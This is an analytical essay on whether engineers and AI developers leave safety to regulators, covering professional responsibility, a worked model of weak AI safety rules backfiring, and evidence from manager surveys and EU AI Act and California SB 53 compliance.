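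Van Gorp and Van de Poel object that the team defined safety too narrowly and neglected traffic safety. The team had a partial excuse, since strength rules written for metal did not fit the new material. But it had no such excuse for ignoring the guards, because a cyclist needs protection from the wheels whatever the trailer is made of. The engineers could reply that this was only a feasibility study and that the authorities would have to certify any finished trailer before it went on the road. This is a fair defense of leaving out the guards, which somebody could add later. It is a much weaker defense of neglecting where the heavy parts go, since moving them late could mean redesigning the whole structure, and an inspector might have no rule about their placement.

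The team should have noticed that its drawings affected both the trailer's weight and cyclists' safety. Nobody expected it to know how to balance the two, but it should then have asked someone who understood road accidents. The Danish roboticists made a similar mistake when they chose indicator lights without discussing the people who would work with them.

### Rules that leave room for judgement

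Coeckelbergh argues that more regulation need not mean less responsibility for engineers, because constraints can help them exercise their autonomy. He uses "autonomy" to mean the ability to make professional judgements on principles they accept as their own, not freedom to do as they like. If a manager wants to skip a safety test, for example, regulation may be what Coeckelbergh calls an engineer's "ethical life jacket", because she can point to the law that requires the test.

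Whether engineers can leave safety to regulators depends largely on the type of rule. A prescriptive rule might require a firewall every six metres on a ship. Inspectors can check this easily and engineers know what is required, but they may treat compliance as a formality, and the rule may not suit an unusual ship. A goal-setting rule lets them put the firewalls elsewhere if they can show that the ship is safe. Britain has moved towards goal setting, partly because of the explosions that killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Offshore oil companies must show that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable". This makes their engineers think about risk, but leaves them unsure whether the regulator will accept their reasoning. An engineer under a goal-setting law can't really leave safety to the regulator, because the law requires her to work out what safety involves.

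Coeckelbergh also wants engineers to develop moral imagination, the ability to notice that a design raises a moral question, understand how a victim would experience its failure, and think of alternatives. The trailer team seems to have lacked this more than it lacked rules. He thinks people who are told exactly what to do tend to stop thinking about why. This fits the health-care developer's remark that strict rules made the firm think about ethics "even less". But his argument is philosophical, and he calls for research into what encourages moral imagination at work.

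### Two ways to read a mammogram

An engineer who builds AI software to mark suspicious areas on mammograms for radiologists to examine is working on a product with an established form, since the FDA approved the first such program in 1998. Companies can often sell a new medical device in the United States by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The new device must have the same intended use, and any new technology in it must not raise different questions about safety and effectiveness. These requirements are close to a legal test for normal design. An international standard, ISO 14971, also sets out how manufacturers should analyse risks, including those from foreseeable misuse.

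On many questions this engineer can reasonably follow the rules. She should not decide on her own, for instance, that reducing false alarms justifies missing a few more cancers. But FDA clearance doesn't establish whether the program works equally well on a particular hospital's scanners, or whether radiologists will trust it too much after a year. Somebody has to keep checking, and she is well placed to say what to look for. She also has to know the rules she relies on, but the US health-care developers interviewed in 2019 and 2020 often did not know the relevant rules.

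If her company then removes the radiologist and sends results straight to patients, the design becomes radical even if the code stays the same, because the evidence for the earlier product was based on a doctor catching its errors. Van Gorp and Van de Poel make a similar point about driverless vehicles. Traffic law written for vehicles with drivers no longer fits them, although its aim of safe traffic still applies.

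Suppose a patient uploads the same mammogram to a general-purpose model and asks whether she has cancer. Whether US law treats a product as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do, and this maker may have claimed no medical purpose. Van Gorp defines a regulative framework as the rules for a class of products with a specific function, and a general-purpose model has no specific function. That matters more than whether the design is radical. Even if a new language model counts as normal design because it works on the same principle as the previous version, no adequate framework existed for the previous version either.

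Existing rules for such models, mainly in the European Union and California, let a model's maker decide most of what it should answer. The US review framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check whether it meets any of the five conditions. The model's engineer therefore can't treat the patient's question as settled. She can measure how often the model misreads mammograms, ask radiologists and patients how it should respond, and tell the FDA about the gap. If she decided alone that the model should always refuse, she would be imposing her own values on patients who have no doctor to ask.

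### The dangers of private judgement

Engineers who rely on their own judgement may be wrong. The team behind the ultralight car in Van Gorp's research, at Delft University of Technology, wanted to build a family car of at most 400 kilograms, a third of the usual weight. A car that light could not do very well in Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme. The team rejected the tests, partly on the serious moral ground that they favour the safety of people inside a car at the expense of sustainability. But the team also decided that the driver should feel a little vulnerable, because members had noticed that they took more risks in modern cars than in an old Citroën 2CV. Most of them were students with little design experience, and their impressions were weak evidence for a choice that could kill passengers.

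Engineers can also be partisan. An AI engineer may own shares in her employer or hold strong political views, and the people who use her model cannot vote her out. Coeckelbergh accepts that society doesn't know how morally mature its engineers are, and he thinks this makes it reasonable to regulate them.

These objections are strong against engineers who decide alone, but much weaker against those who test, warn and consult. Van de Poel and Royakkers prefer a model in which engineers think about broader issues without deciding them alone. An engineer who considers a framework morally wrong can try to change it, or report its flaws to the government or her professional association. She can also depart from it where the law leaves room, but Van de Poel and Royakkers warn that radical design may bring unexpected risks.

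An engineer who speaks up may also lose her job. Van de Poel and Royakkers describe three engineers on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system in California who had warned their managers since 1969 that its automatic train control might be unsafe. They took their concerns to the board in 1971, a newspaper published the story, and their employer dismissed them in March 1972. That October, three weeks after the trains began carrying passengers, an accident injured several people. The engineers' professional association supported them in court, but they settled for a reported $25,000 each.

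### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

People can also use the threat of replacement as an excuse, and the Danish consultant who doubted that refusing a project would save any jobs came close to doing so. Michael Davis (2010) sets out the reasoning in *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces*. If someone else would do the work anyway, my doing it isn't necessary for the harm, so I am not its cause and not responsible for it. Davis answers with the example of two hunters who shoot the same bystander at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither was necessary, yet it would be odd to excuse both hunters.

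This reply defeats the excuse as a defence against blame. It doesn't show that refusing would prevent the harm, and forward-looking responsibility is about preventing harm. An engineer who expects a willing replacement may do more good by producing something the replacement can't easily undo, such as a documented test result, than by refusing. Davis also argues that shared professional standards make willing replacements hard to find. This argument is less convincing for AI, because people can build most AI systems without a licence or membership of a professional body.

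Davis rejects other common excuses as well:

| Excuse | Davis's reply |
|---|---|
| Too many people took part | Outsiders may not know whom to blame, but participants know more about their own part and can choose to answer for the outcome |
| The failure had too many causes | Engineers can investigate and fix a fault before anyone knows who caused it |
| The employer left no choice | Engineers can resign, and in practice superiors accept many of their decisions |
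| Nobody could have known | Ignorance may remove blame, but not the duty to explain what happened and prevent a repeat |
| Technology is neutral | Good engineering includes designing against foreseeable misuse |

His underlying claim is that such facts don't determine who is responsible, because people can take on responsibility, as engineers have done through their professional codes. This shows that AI practitioners outside those professions could also accept responsibility, but it doesn't show that they have.

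One of Davis's examples also shows why voluntary responsibility needs to be backed by a regulator. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, killed three patients and seriously injured three others in the 1980s. Davis credits its maker with investigating the failures and publishing a detailed analysis. But the company at first denied that the machine could have given an overdose, and the FDA had to press it for a plan to correct the faults.

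### A duty to organize

Davis concedes that an individual engineer may be powerless when a safer practice would raise her company's prices above its competitors'. He answers that engineers can act through their profession, which can adopt a common standard and ask insurers or the government to enforce it. *Just a Cog in the Machine?* (Spruit, Hoople and Rolfe, 2015) considers nanotechnology researchers, who have no strong profession to act through because they come from many disciplines and it is hard to say who belongs to the field. The paper argues that an individual researcher's responsibility is therefore a duty to collectivize, or to help form a group that can do what its members cannot do separately. It is similarly hard to say who belongs to the field of AI, since its practitioners include academics, product managers and open-source volunteers.

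It is unclear how much the duty requires of each person, and each could wait for the others to begin. Still, practitioners who want future law to settle a question can act on the duty in the meantime by giving legislators evidence, helping to draft technical standards, and publicly supporting a rule that would bind their own employer.

Groups of engineers can be mistaken or partisan too. The refrigeration engineers' society required in its safety code that coolants not burn, and an environmental group and one manufacturer did more than the society to overturn that requirement. A body of AI practitioners would need to give people outside the field a real say in its standards.

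## How could a safety rule lead a developer to do less?

A safety rule that binds one firm can give another firm a reason to do less safety work. If the law makes the company that sells a hiring tool responsible for bringing it up to standard, the company that supplied the underlying language model can do less and still count on an acceptable product. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modeled this incentive mathematically in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. They say a rule backfires when the final product is less safe than it would have been without the rule.

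### Two companies and one product

In the model, a general-purpose developer trains an AI system and brings it to some level of safety. A specialist then adapts the system for a particular use, and can raise its safety further but not lower it. The two share the revenue. The symbols are:

- b₀, the level of safety at which the developer hands the system over
- b₁, the safety of the final product
- r, the revenue that each unit of final safety brings in
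- d, the developer's share of that revenue, between 0 and 1
- c₀ and c₁, which set how expensive safety is for the developer and the specialist

Each company's payoff is its share of the revenue minus the cost of its own safety effort:

Developer: d·r·b₁ − c₀·b₀²

Specialist: (1 − d)·r·b₁ − c₁·(b₁ − b₀)²

Because the cost terms are squared, each further improvement costs more than the last. The specialist pays only for the safety it adds. If either company drops out, both get nothing.

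The developer has to predict how much safety the specialist will add. An extra unit of safety earns the specialist (1 − d)·r and costs it 2·c₁·(b₁ − b₀) at the margin. The specialist stops when the two are equal, so it adds (1 − d)·r / (2·c₁) however safe the system already was. The developer therefore knows that each unit of safety it leaves out will also be missing from the final product. An extra unit of b₀ earns the developer d·r and costs it 2·c₀·b₀ at the margin, so it chooses b₀ = d·r / (2·c₀).

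If a rule sets a minimum safety level for the specialist, the specialist chooses either that minimum or the level it would have reached anyway, whichever is higher. It drops out only if it would lose money. When the minimum is higher, the specialist makes up for whatever the developer left out.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose r = 2, c₀ = c₁ = 1, and the companies split the revenue evenly, so each earns 1 for every unit of final safety. The table shows the outcome under different rules.

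| Rule | b₀ | b₁ | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Floor of 0.7 on the specialist | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Floor of 0.8 on the specialist | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Floor of 1.2 on the specialist | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Floor of 0.6 on the developer | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Floors of 0.6 on the developer and 1.2 on the specialist | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

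Without a rule, a developer that did no safety work would see final safety fall from 1.0 to 0.5, losing 0.5 in revenue to save 0.25 in costs. If a rule holds the specialist to a minimum of 0.8, final safety falls only to 0.8. The developer then stops investing, because it loses only 0.2 in revenue and still saves 0.25. The specialist has to do all the safety work and earns only 0.16, but it would earn nothing if it dropped out.

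The same comparison shows that floors between 0.75 and 1.0 reduce safety, while lower floors change nothing. For any floor up to 1.0, the specialist can comply without help, and a developer that invests nothing earns exactly the value of the floor. If the developer keeps investing, it earns 0.75. It therefore stops investing when the floor is above 0.75, and final safety drops to the floor.

A floor above 1.0 raises safety, even if it applies only to the specialist. The specialist can't afford to meet it alone, so the developer contributes just enough to keep the specialist in business and takes all the profit. The floors that reduce safety are those slightly below what the companies would have achieved anyway. A regulator could easily set one by accident, for instance by writing current practice into law and relaxing it a little so that most firms can comply.

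### When rules backfire in general

Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum safety requirement for the specialist will backfire in every game of this kind, as long as costs rise with the square of the effort and both companies receive part of the revenue. The result also requires that the developer do some safety work without the rule, since otherwise it has none to cut, and that the specialist make a profit the developer can reduce. The researchers expect the result to hold for steeper cost curves too.

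The proof shows only that such floors exist. Their range can be narrow, especially when the developer receives little of the revenue. If the developer's share in the example were a fifth instead of a half, only floors between 0.9 and 1.0 would backfire.

The paper also lets the companies bargain over the split once they know the rule, which can make backfiring less likely. If they choose the split with the largest combined payoff, they would respond to the floor of 0.8 by giving the developer slightly less than 40% of the revenue. At that share, the developer no longer gains by stopping, and final safety stays at 1.0. Only floors above about 0.88 would still backfire. In the paper's own example of this kind of bargaining, with r = 1, safety falls only from 0.50 to 0.49. Backfiring also appeared in simulations with other standard ways of bargaining. The effect therefore doesn't depend on a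 fixed split, though a fixed split can make it look larger.

### Why a rule for both companies can help both

At the safety levels in the last row of the table, both companies earn more than they would with no rule, and the product is safer. They could have agreed to these levels without a rule, but neither could trust the other to keep the agreement. If the developer voluntarily raised its safety to 0.6, the specialist would still add only its usual 0.5, and the developer would earn 0.74, less than before. Floors on both companies solve this problem by making the agreement binding.

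Laufer and colleagues prove that a suitable pair of small increases always exists under the same conditions. They suggest this could explain why some companies openly ask for regulation. On this account, a company that calls for rules may want them to apply to its business partners as much as to its competitors.

Stricter rules help the companies only up to a point. In the example, their payoffs peak at 1.00 each, with floors of 1.0 on the developer and 2.0 on the specialist. If the floors rise further in the same proportion, the payoffs fall, and above 1.5 and 3.0 both companies would be better off with no rule. The public might still prefer the stricter floors, since the payoffs leave out the harm that an unsafe product does to other people.

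### Safety as a single number

The model treats all harms, including bias, physical danger and deception, as one quantity, and it assumes that the specialist can replace any safety the developer leaves out. In practice, a hiring-software vendor may be able to filter a language model's offensive answers but will find it much harder to correct a bias from training data the vendor has never seen. If the specialist cannot make up the shortfall, a developer that stops investing may be left with no product to sell, so it has less reason to stop. But if the regulator measures only the harms that a specialist can fix, the product could pass while the other harms get worse.

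Laufer and colleagues relaxed the assumption slightly by adding performance as a second quantity. They simulated 49,686 combinations of floors and revenue shares and again found that a floor backfired when it was slightly below the unregulated level and applied mainly to the specialist. In further simulations, they varied how much working on safety and performance together adds to the cost. When only the specialist faced a floor, the developer worked only on performance and left safety to the specialist.

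### Imperfect enforcement

In practice, specialists have more choices than complying fully or leaving the market. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on how companies handle AI's harms, warns of "symbolic compliance", in which a firm adopts the required documents and reviews without making its product much safer. Regulators may also enforce a strict duty leniently. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, regulators' policies often state or imply that a firm which followed official guidance need only fix the problem going forward. In effect, this reduces an absolute duty to something like due diligence.

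Weak enforcement could make backfiring worse or prevent it, depending on whether the developer expects the specialist to comply. Suppose the developer trusts the specialist to meet the floor of 0.8 and invests nothing, but the specialist only pretends to comply and adds its usual 0.5. Final safety is 0.5, half of what it would have been without the rule. The specialist has a motive to cheat, because it earns 0.25 by cheating and 0.16 by complying. But if the developer expects the cheating, it knows that nobody will make up for its neglect, so it keeps investing 0.5 and the rule has no effect.

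### Liability and a rival model

Neither company in the model pays compensation when the product hurts someone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economics of accident law to argue that when several parties could each reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability will tend to invest too little in reducing it.

Adding liability to the example does not always solve the problem. Suppose the developer saves an extra 0.2 in compensation for every unit of final safety. Unregulated safety rises to 1.1, and the developer no longer gains by stopping when the floor is 0.8. But a floor of 0.9 still backfires, because the compensation the developer owes depends on the final product's safety, which the specialist can still provide. Liability would more reliably keep the developer from stopping if courts judged whether the developer's own work was adequate. It would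 then act much like a floor on the developer.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a similar supply chain and finds no backfiring. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for a customer-service chatbot. The firms lose money when, for instance, the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. The provider decides how much to invest in safety before it negotiates its fees, so a safer model lets it charge more.

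The two models give different results mainly because the downstream firms behave differently. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist adds the same amount of safety however safe the developer's technology is, and only a safety floor makes it compensate for a careless developer. The firms in Tsoy's model compensate even without a rule, because they invest until their product is as safe as they want it to be. A floor below that level changes nothing. A higher floor makes the firms do more and never makes the provider do less, though a very strict one may lead firms to stop using the provider's technology. A floor on the provider alone may let the firms do less, but total safety effort doesn't fall.

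Whether a weak rule backfires depends on how specialists respond to a less safe model when no rule applies. The IBM team that worked around a security flaw in another team's tool responded as the firms Tsoy describes do, but a specialist can only compensate for faults it knows about. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, so his result gives little reassurance about the most dangerous systems.

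### Developers with a conscience

In both models, companies care only about money, but most of the practitioners interviewed accepted at least some responsibility for preventing harm. The effect of that attitude depends on what they feel responsible for.

A developer that cares how safe the final product is behaves like one that pays compensation. It invests more, but it may still leave the work to a specialist who has to do it anyway. But suppose a developer insists on doing its own part, and its engineers refuse to hand over anything with a safety level below 0.25, half of what they would normally deliver. Under the floor of 0.8, doing this minimum would earn the company about 0.74, less than the 0.75 it gets by investing fully. The company therefore goes back to investing 0.5, and final safety returns to 1.0. In this example, even a modest professional standard stops the rule from backfiring.

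### A rule that has not passed yet

In Laufer and colleagues' model, the regulator announces the rule before anyone bargains or invests, and everyone knows it will apply. The model therefore covers practitioners who leave a problem to existing law, but not those who leave it to a law they only expect.

The paper doesn't consider a rule that might not pass, but the example can be extended to one. Suppose the companies have fixed an even split, and the floor of 0.8 will pass or fail after the developer finishes its work but before the specialist starts. The developer keeps investing 0.5 unless it thinks the rule has more than an 80% chance of passing. If it puts the chance at 90%, it cuts its investment to 0.05. If the rule then passes, final safety will be 0.8. If it fails, the specialist will add its usual 0.5 to the developer's 0.05, and final safety will be 0.55.

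On this reasoning, the risk is that a profit-seeking developer does less because a rule looks almost certain, and the rule then arrives late or not at all. A vague hope that legislators will act one day should not have this effect. The EU's requirements for high-risk AI systems looked almost certain before legislators postponed them. The two-company example fits them only loosely, though, because they apply to the maker of the final system as well as to some of the firms that use it.

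### The minimum as all that anyone owes

An expected rule could also lead a company to do less on safety even if it has no other company to rely on. A company that would have done more than the law requires might come to see the legal minimum as all it owes. The specialist in Laufer and colleagues' model never does this, because a legal minimum doesn't change what extra safety is worth to it, so the explanation would have to be psychological.

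A safety rule could lead a developer to do less by changing how they see the decision. In *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) found that when self-interest conflicted with the common good, people cooperated less under a weak system of penalties than under none. The penalties seemed to make people see the decision as a business one instead of an ethical one. The public-sector practitioner in Australia who put "is this legal?" ahead of the nebulous ethical question described a similar shift.

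A law may reduce developers' voluntary effort less than an order from a suspicious boss would. In the experiment reported in *Legitimacy of control*, a minimum requirement reduced voluntary effort less when it was not aimed at one particular person. A general law doesn't single anyone out, so developers may resent it less.

If expected laws reduce safety effort in this way, effort would fall most at firms that already do more than the draft requires, and hardly at all at firms that do less. The firms that cut back would also stay near the minimum after the law takes effect. Before then, some may even decide that they have no obligations, because the law does not yet require anything.

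### Waiting for the final text

Developers may also postpone safety work because they fear having to do it twice. A vendor could spend a year building tests for one measure of bias, then find that the official standard requires another. Schwark (2009), in *The influence of regulatory uncertainty on investments*, cites an American programme of the 1970s and 1980s meant to encourage companies to develop synthetic fuels. Flaws in the policy left companies unsure about it, and they hesitated to invest. The parallel is loose because that programme offered incentives and did not threaten penalties.

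A firm waiting for a rule to be finalized has good reason to delay choosing a bias measure or documentation format, but much less reason to delay fixing a known fault, which will be worth fixing under any plausible rule. Its effort should also recover once the text is final, unlike that of a firm that has settled for the minimum. That recovery would not help applicants whom a hiring tool had wrongly rejected in the meantime, and each new delay to the rules would extend the wait. Uncertainty doesn't always make firms wait, however. *Waiting or Acting* reports that polluting firms responded to it with more green innovation.

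### Acting early to stop or shape a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents a theory in which the threat of regulation has the opposite effect and makes firms do more. Getting a law passed is costly for the public, because people have to organise and lobby. Firms can therefore prevent a law by improving voluntarily until its remaining benefit is less than the cost of campaigning for it. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 4. If firms voluntarily provide improvements worth 7, the law would add only 3, so the public has no reason to campaign.

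In this invented case, the public gets a benefit of 7 instead of 10 but doesn't have to pay for a campaign. Unless the improvements are hard to reverse, they last only as long as the threat of a law. If campaigners lose interest or a new government rules out legislation, the firms have less reason to continue. The theory predicts that firms will make the most voluntary effort when a law is a real possibility but they can still prevent it, since a company that thinks a law is inevitable has no reason to try to stop it.

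A developer may try to influence what the law says. Innes and Sam (2008) list several reasons a company might cut pollution voluntarily, including the hope of prompting stricter standards that raise its competitors' costs. An AI company that already runs expensive safety tests could benefit similarly from a law that requires everyone to run them. Such a company would want the law to pass, and would probably put most of its early effort into reducing the harms it expects regulators to measure. Innes and Sam also mention motives that don't depend on a new law, such as avoiding liability, boycotts and frequent inspections. So an increase in safety effort before a law passes doesn't by itself show that the prospect of the law caused it.

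## What happens to safety effort when developers expect regulation?

Companies change for many reasons in the years before a law takes effect, so the clearest evidence would come from randomly varying what people expect. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024) did this with US managers whose companies might use AI, in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*. The same four researchers give the full figures in a longer working paper, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019).

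The researchers collected 2,610 responses online in August 2019. They dropped people who were not managers, worked at businesses with fewer than 50 employees, or had not paid attention, which left 1,245 managers in health care, retail and transport. A control group read that businesses using AI should think about transparency, bias, safety and privacy. Four other groups read about one kind of law instead:

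- a general AI law, the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make firms report their systems' effects on matters such as safety and bias to the government
- the plans of the federal agency that regulates the manager's own industry
- existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights
- California's new privacy law

The managers then answered questions about their plans and concerns. The table shows how each group differed from the control group, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

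| Text about | Importance of safety | Business processes that would use AI | Share of AI budget for strategy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI law | +0.24 (0.07 to 0.41) | −0.55 (−1.06 to −0.04) | +3.0 (0.6 to 5.4) |
| Industry's agency | +0.30 (0.11 to 0.49) | −0.39 (−0.87 to 0.10) | +2.2 (−0.1 to 4.6) |
| Existing law | +0.25 (0.05 to 0.45) | −0.62 (−1.10 to −0.14) | +2.7 (0.0 to 5.5) |
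| Privacy law | +0.19 (0.01 to 0.38) | −0.44 (−0.83 to −0.06) | +0.4 (−2.0 to 2.8) |

The safety figures are in standard deviations of the managers' underlying opinion. An increase of 0.25 would move a manager from the middle of the control group to about its 60th percentile, so the effects are modest.

Managers planned to use AI in 3.4 business processes on average, and reading the text about a general law reduced this number by about 16%. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, a summary by the researchers, reports a reduction for all four texts, but the reduction for the agency text could easily be due to chance. The reductions were mainly at firms with revenue below $10 million.

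The extra money for strategy came partly from the budget for training employees to use AI, but this cut is less certain than the increase. Even the largest cut, 2.3 points after the text about a general law, has an interval that includes zero (−5.0 to 0.3). Spending on "AI strategy" is a poor measure of safety effort, because it could pay for a bias review or for a plan to sell more. The texts had no clear effect on the share of the budget for research, on plans for new products or on concern about layoffs. Even the text about a general law, which would require reports on discrimination, hardly changed how much managers cared about bias.

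### Did the managers hand responsibility to the government?

The managers also said who was primarily responsible for ethical issues with AI in their business. About 39% chose managers, 21% the vendors of AI packages, 17% engineers, 17% the government and 4% the courts. None of the four texts clearly made managers more likely to choose the government. Managers who read the text about agencies were more likely to choose the courts, but that was the only clear effect among 20 comparisons, and about one would be expected by chance.

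This experiment is the closest anyone has come to testing whether news of regulation makes people in business disown a problem, and it found no sign that it does. However, retail managers who read about a general law cared less about privacy than the control group did, and Lee, Larsen and colleagues suggest that clearer rules had reassured them. But the researchers made 60 such comparisons by industry, so about three should look significant by chance.

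There is also reason to doubt that the prospect of a law caused the greater concern for safety. The text for transport managers described an agency that wanted to remove barriers to driverless cars and preferred voluntary guidance to new rules. Yet their concern for safety rose by 0.57, compared with 0.31 for health-care managers who read that the FDA planned to approve AI products in advance. The estimates are too imprecise to rank the two industries. Still, if reading about lighter regulation raises concern for safety as much as reading about stricter regulation, the texts may just have reminded managers of safety.

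The managers were deciding whether to adopt AI, and few were building it. They spent about seven minutes on the survey, and nobody checked what they did afterwards. Their greater concern counts a little against the prediction that people treat an expected legal minimum as all they owe, but they could report concern without acting on it. Waiting for the final text of a law probably doesn't explain their reluctance to adopt AI, because existing law reduced adoption at least as much as future law did. Fear of being sued explains it better. The experiment can't test whether a rule makes AI less safe, since it involved no supplier who could leave safety work to someone else.

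### Preparing for the EU AI Act

Evidence on how developers actually prepare is less clear. Developers in Europe had two years' notice of the AI Act's high-risk requirements before legislators postponed them. In *From Obligation to Specification*, Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 professionals in late February and early March 2026 and interviewed ten experts, mostly in Germany. At the time, the requirements were still due to take effect that August, although IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that the European Commission had proposed a delay the previous November.

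Fourteen of the 15 considered the Act at least "rather important" to their organisation or projects. Six were experimenting with measures or adapting their processes, four were only monitoring developments, and one reported having requirements fully in place. Seven spent less than ten hours a month checking their projects against any legal duties.

This looks partly like waiting, since some respondents were unsure how to apply the Act to their projects, but the main complaint was about capacity. One respondent struggled to find time for the Act alongside daily delivery pressures, and interviewees from industry described work on it as best-effort. Final standards won't help a team that is short of staff. Lai and colleagues asked only once, so they couldn't tell whether preparation increased later. Respondents with high-risk projects rated the Act as more important than the others did but reported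 being less ready for it, though there were only about five of them.

Larger companies also differ in how they respond. Among the interviewees in *Enterprise Architecture as a Dynamic Capability for Scalable and Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), one worked at a company that was changing its operating model because of the Act, and another was not aware that anyone had considered it. A third described using the Act as a "base level" everywhere, with "top ups" where another country's law required more. By this account, a European law can raise standards elsewhere, but the additions the interviewee mentioned came from other laws, not from the company's own view of what was safe.

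Compliance may take almost no work when a company already does what a rule requires. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes how one company met the Act's requirement to tell people when they are interacting with AI. Its chatbot already had a telling name, a familiar icon and an introductory message, so the team only had to write a file recording this. The review also led the team to discuss marking AI features more consistently, which it saw as a possible improvement rather than a compliance gap. A team that thought it owed only the legal minimum would have had no reason to discuss this.

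### What developers publish about the Act

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) covers many more developers. It reports a search of more than 4.2 million "cards", the pages on which owners describe their models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models and datasets. The cards were collected in September 2026, when duties for general-purpose models had applied for a year and the Commission had recently gained the power to fine their makers. Only 1,394 cards, or 0.033%, mentioned the Act in a relevant way.

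Among the 1,012 model cards that did, 955 claimed compliance or stated who was responsible for it, typically in a sentence or a short paragraph. Some owners told European users that the Act applied to their use of the model. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that such statements are more about who is responsible for compliance than about how to achieve it. One owner argued that a model fell outside the rules because its training had used too little computing power, but the threshold the owner cited comes from non-binding guidance, not the Act.

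These cards show developers dividing responsibility in public, but they give little information about how much effort developers put into safety. The low figure doesn't mean that developers are ignoring the law, because many of the items on the site probably carry no duties under the Act, and companies may keep their compliance records elsewhere. Developers may also claim compliance even if nobody has tested the model.

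A few companies have changed what they offer. The owner of the image generator Stable Diffusion retired two old versions, partly to prepare for the Act's requirements. Meta declined to release an advanced model in the EU and cited regulatory uncertainty, according to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026). Both decisions resemble the managers' plans to use less AI. Withholding a model from a region can protect people there, but it doesn't make the model safer for people elsewhere.

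### The postponement as a test

Legislators postponed the high-risk requirements in June 2026 but left the Act's transparency rules due in August, as Process Excellence Network's *EU AI Act 2026* explains. If deadlines drive effort, work on the high-risk requirements should have slowed that summer compared with work on transparency. None of the researchers who studied preparation for the Act followed the same companies through the change, so their results can't show whether that work slowed.

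Developers' expectations about the EU AI Act could either sustain or weaken their safety effort. Abhishek Sharma, in *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not*, expects business customers to keep asking AI vendors for evidence whatever the legal date, which would give vendors a commercial reason to keep preparing. Raposo (2026), a critic of the Act, thinks in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that its revision was mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. A developer who agrees with her has reason to keep preparing, since the same duties are still coming, but one who expects another delay has less reason to.

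Comparing the two kinds of work could also mislead. The August deadline probably caused a rush of work on transparency, which would make work on the high-risk requirements seem to have slowed even if it hadn't. And some developers may have slowed down long before June, because the Commission proposed the delay seven months before legislators approved it.

### State laws and existing promises

California's law on the most capable models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Comparing companies before and after that date would credit the law with documents they had already written. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of rules and cases, reproduces the legislature's finding that the major developers had voluntarily published safety frameworks. The legislature wanted to make their reporting more consistent. The clearest sign of preparation is a document that Anthropic released with *Sharing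 our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), 13 days before the law took effect. It shows that Anthropic prepared its paperwork for a law with a fixed date, but not whether it did more testing.

Published promises have also become weaker. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of companies' safety frameworks and found that 75% of the changes he traced weakened or removed a commitment. Companies falling back to a legal minimum would behave this way, but so would companies under pressure from competitors. The figure pools revisions by several companies, so it can't separate the two explanations. It also covers only what companies promised, and they may have done more or less than that.

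The effects of SB 53 would be hard to measure in any case. Its main duties fall on developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue. Comparing them with companies just below the thresholds could mislead, because the law may also influence those companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry that companies will deliberately stay below the thresholds. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). It also applies to large developers, many of which will already be following California's rules.

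### What polluters did under legal threat

Pollution is easier to study, because researchers can compare what companies promised with what they released. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested their theory that firms improve voluntarily to head off a law. They used membership of conservation groups as a sign of how likely regulation was, and found that firms cut their toxic releases more where membership was higher. AI research mostly lacks this kind of evidence about how firms behave when they expect a law. However, strong conservation groups can also organise boycotts, so the threat of a law may not have been the only reason for the cuts.

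Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined US industrial facilities that were subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Those that had committed to policing their own compliance were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of penalties. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

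The finding about close monitoring probably carries over to AI. A developer who writes "compliant with the AI Act" on a model card makes the same sort of commitment, and outsiders rarely check it. On this evidence, such a commitment deserves less trust if it is made before inspections begin. The finding about threats is harder to apply, because facilities that volunteered without being threatened may already have cared more about compliance.

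The Clean Air Act case also differs from AI in two important ways. The Act was already in force, so Short and Toffel's results concern how firms behave under existing law rather than while waiting for a new one. Inspectors can also measure what comes out of a chimney, but no comparable measurement exists for most of the harms a hiring tool or a language model might do.

### Escaping blame by delegating

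Developers might also leave safety to a regulator because they expect less blame if something goes wrong. Laboratory experiments show that handing a decision to someone else can reduce blame. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) let participants choose between a fair and an unfair division of money, or pass the choice to another person. Those who lost out could punish the others. When the second person chose the unfair division, that person received most of the punishment. Avoiding blame was also a powerful motive for delegating.

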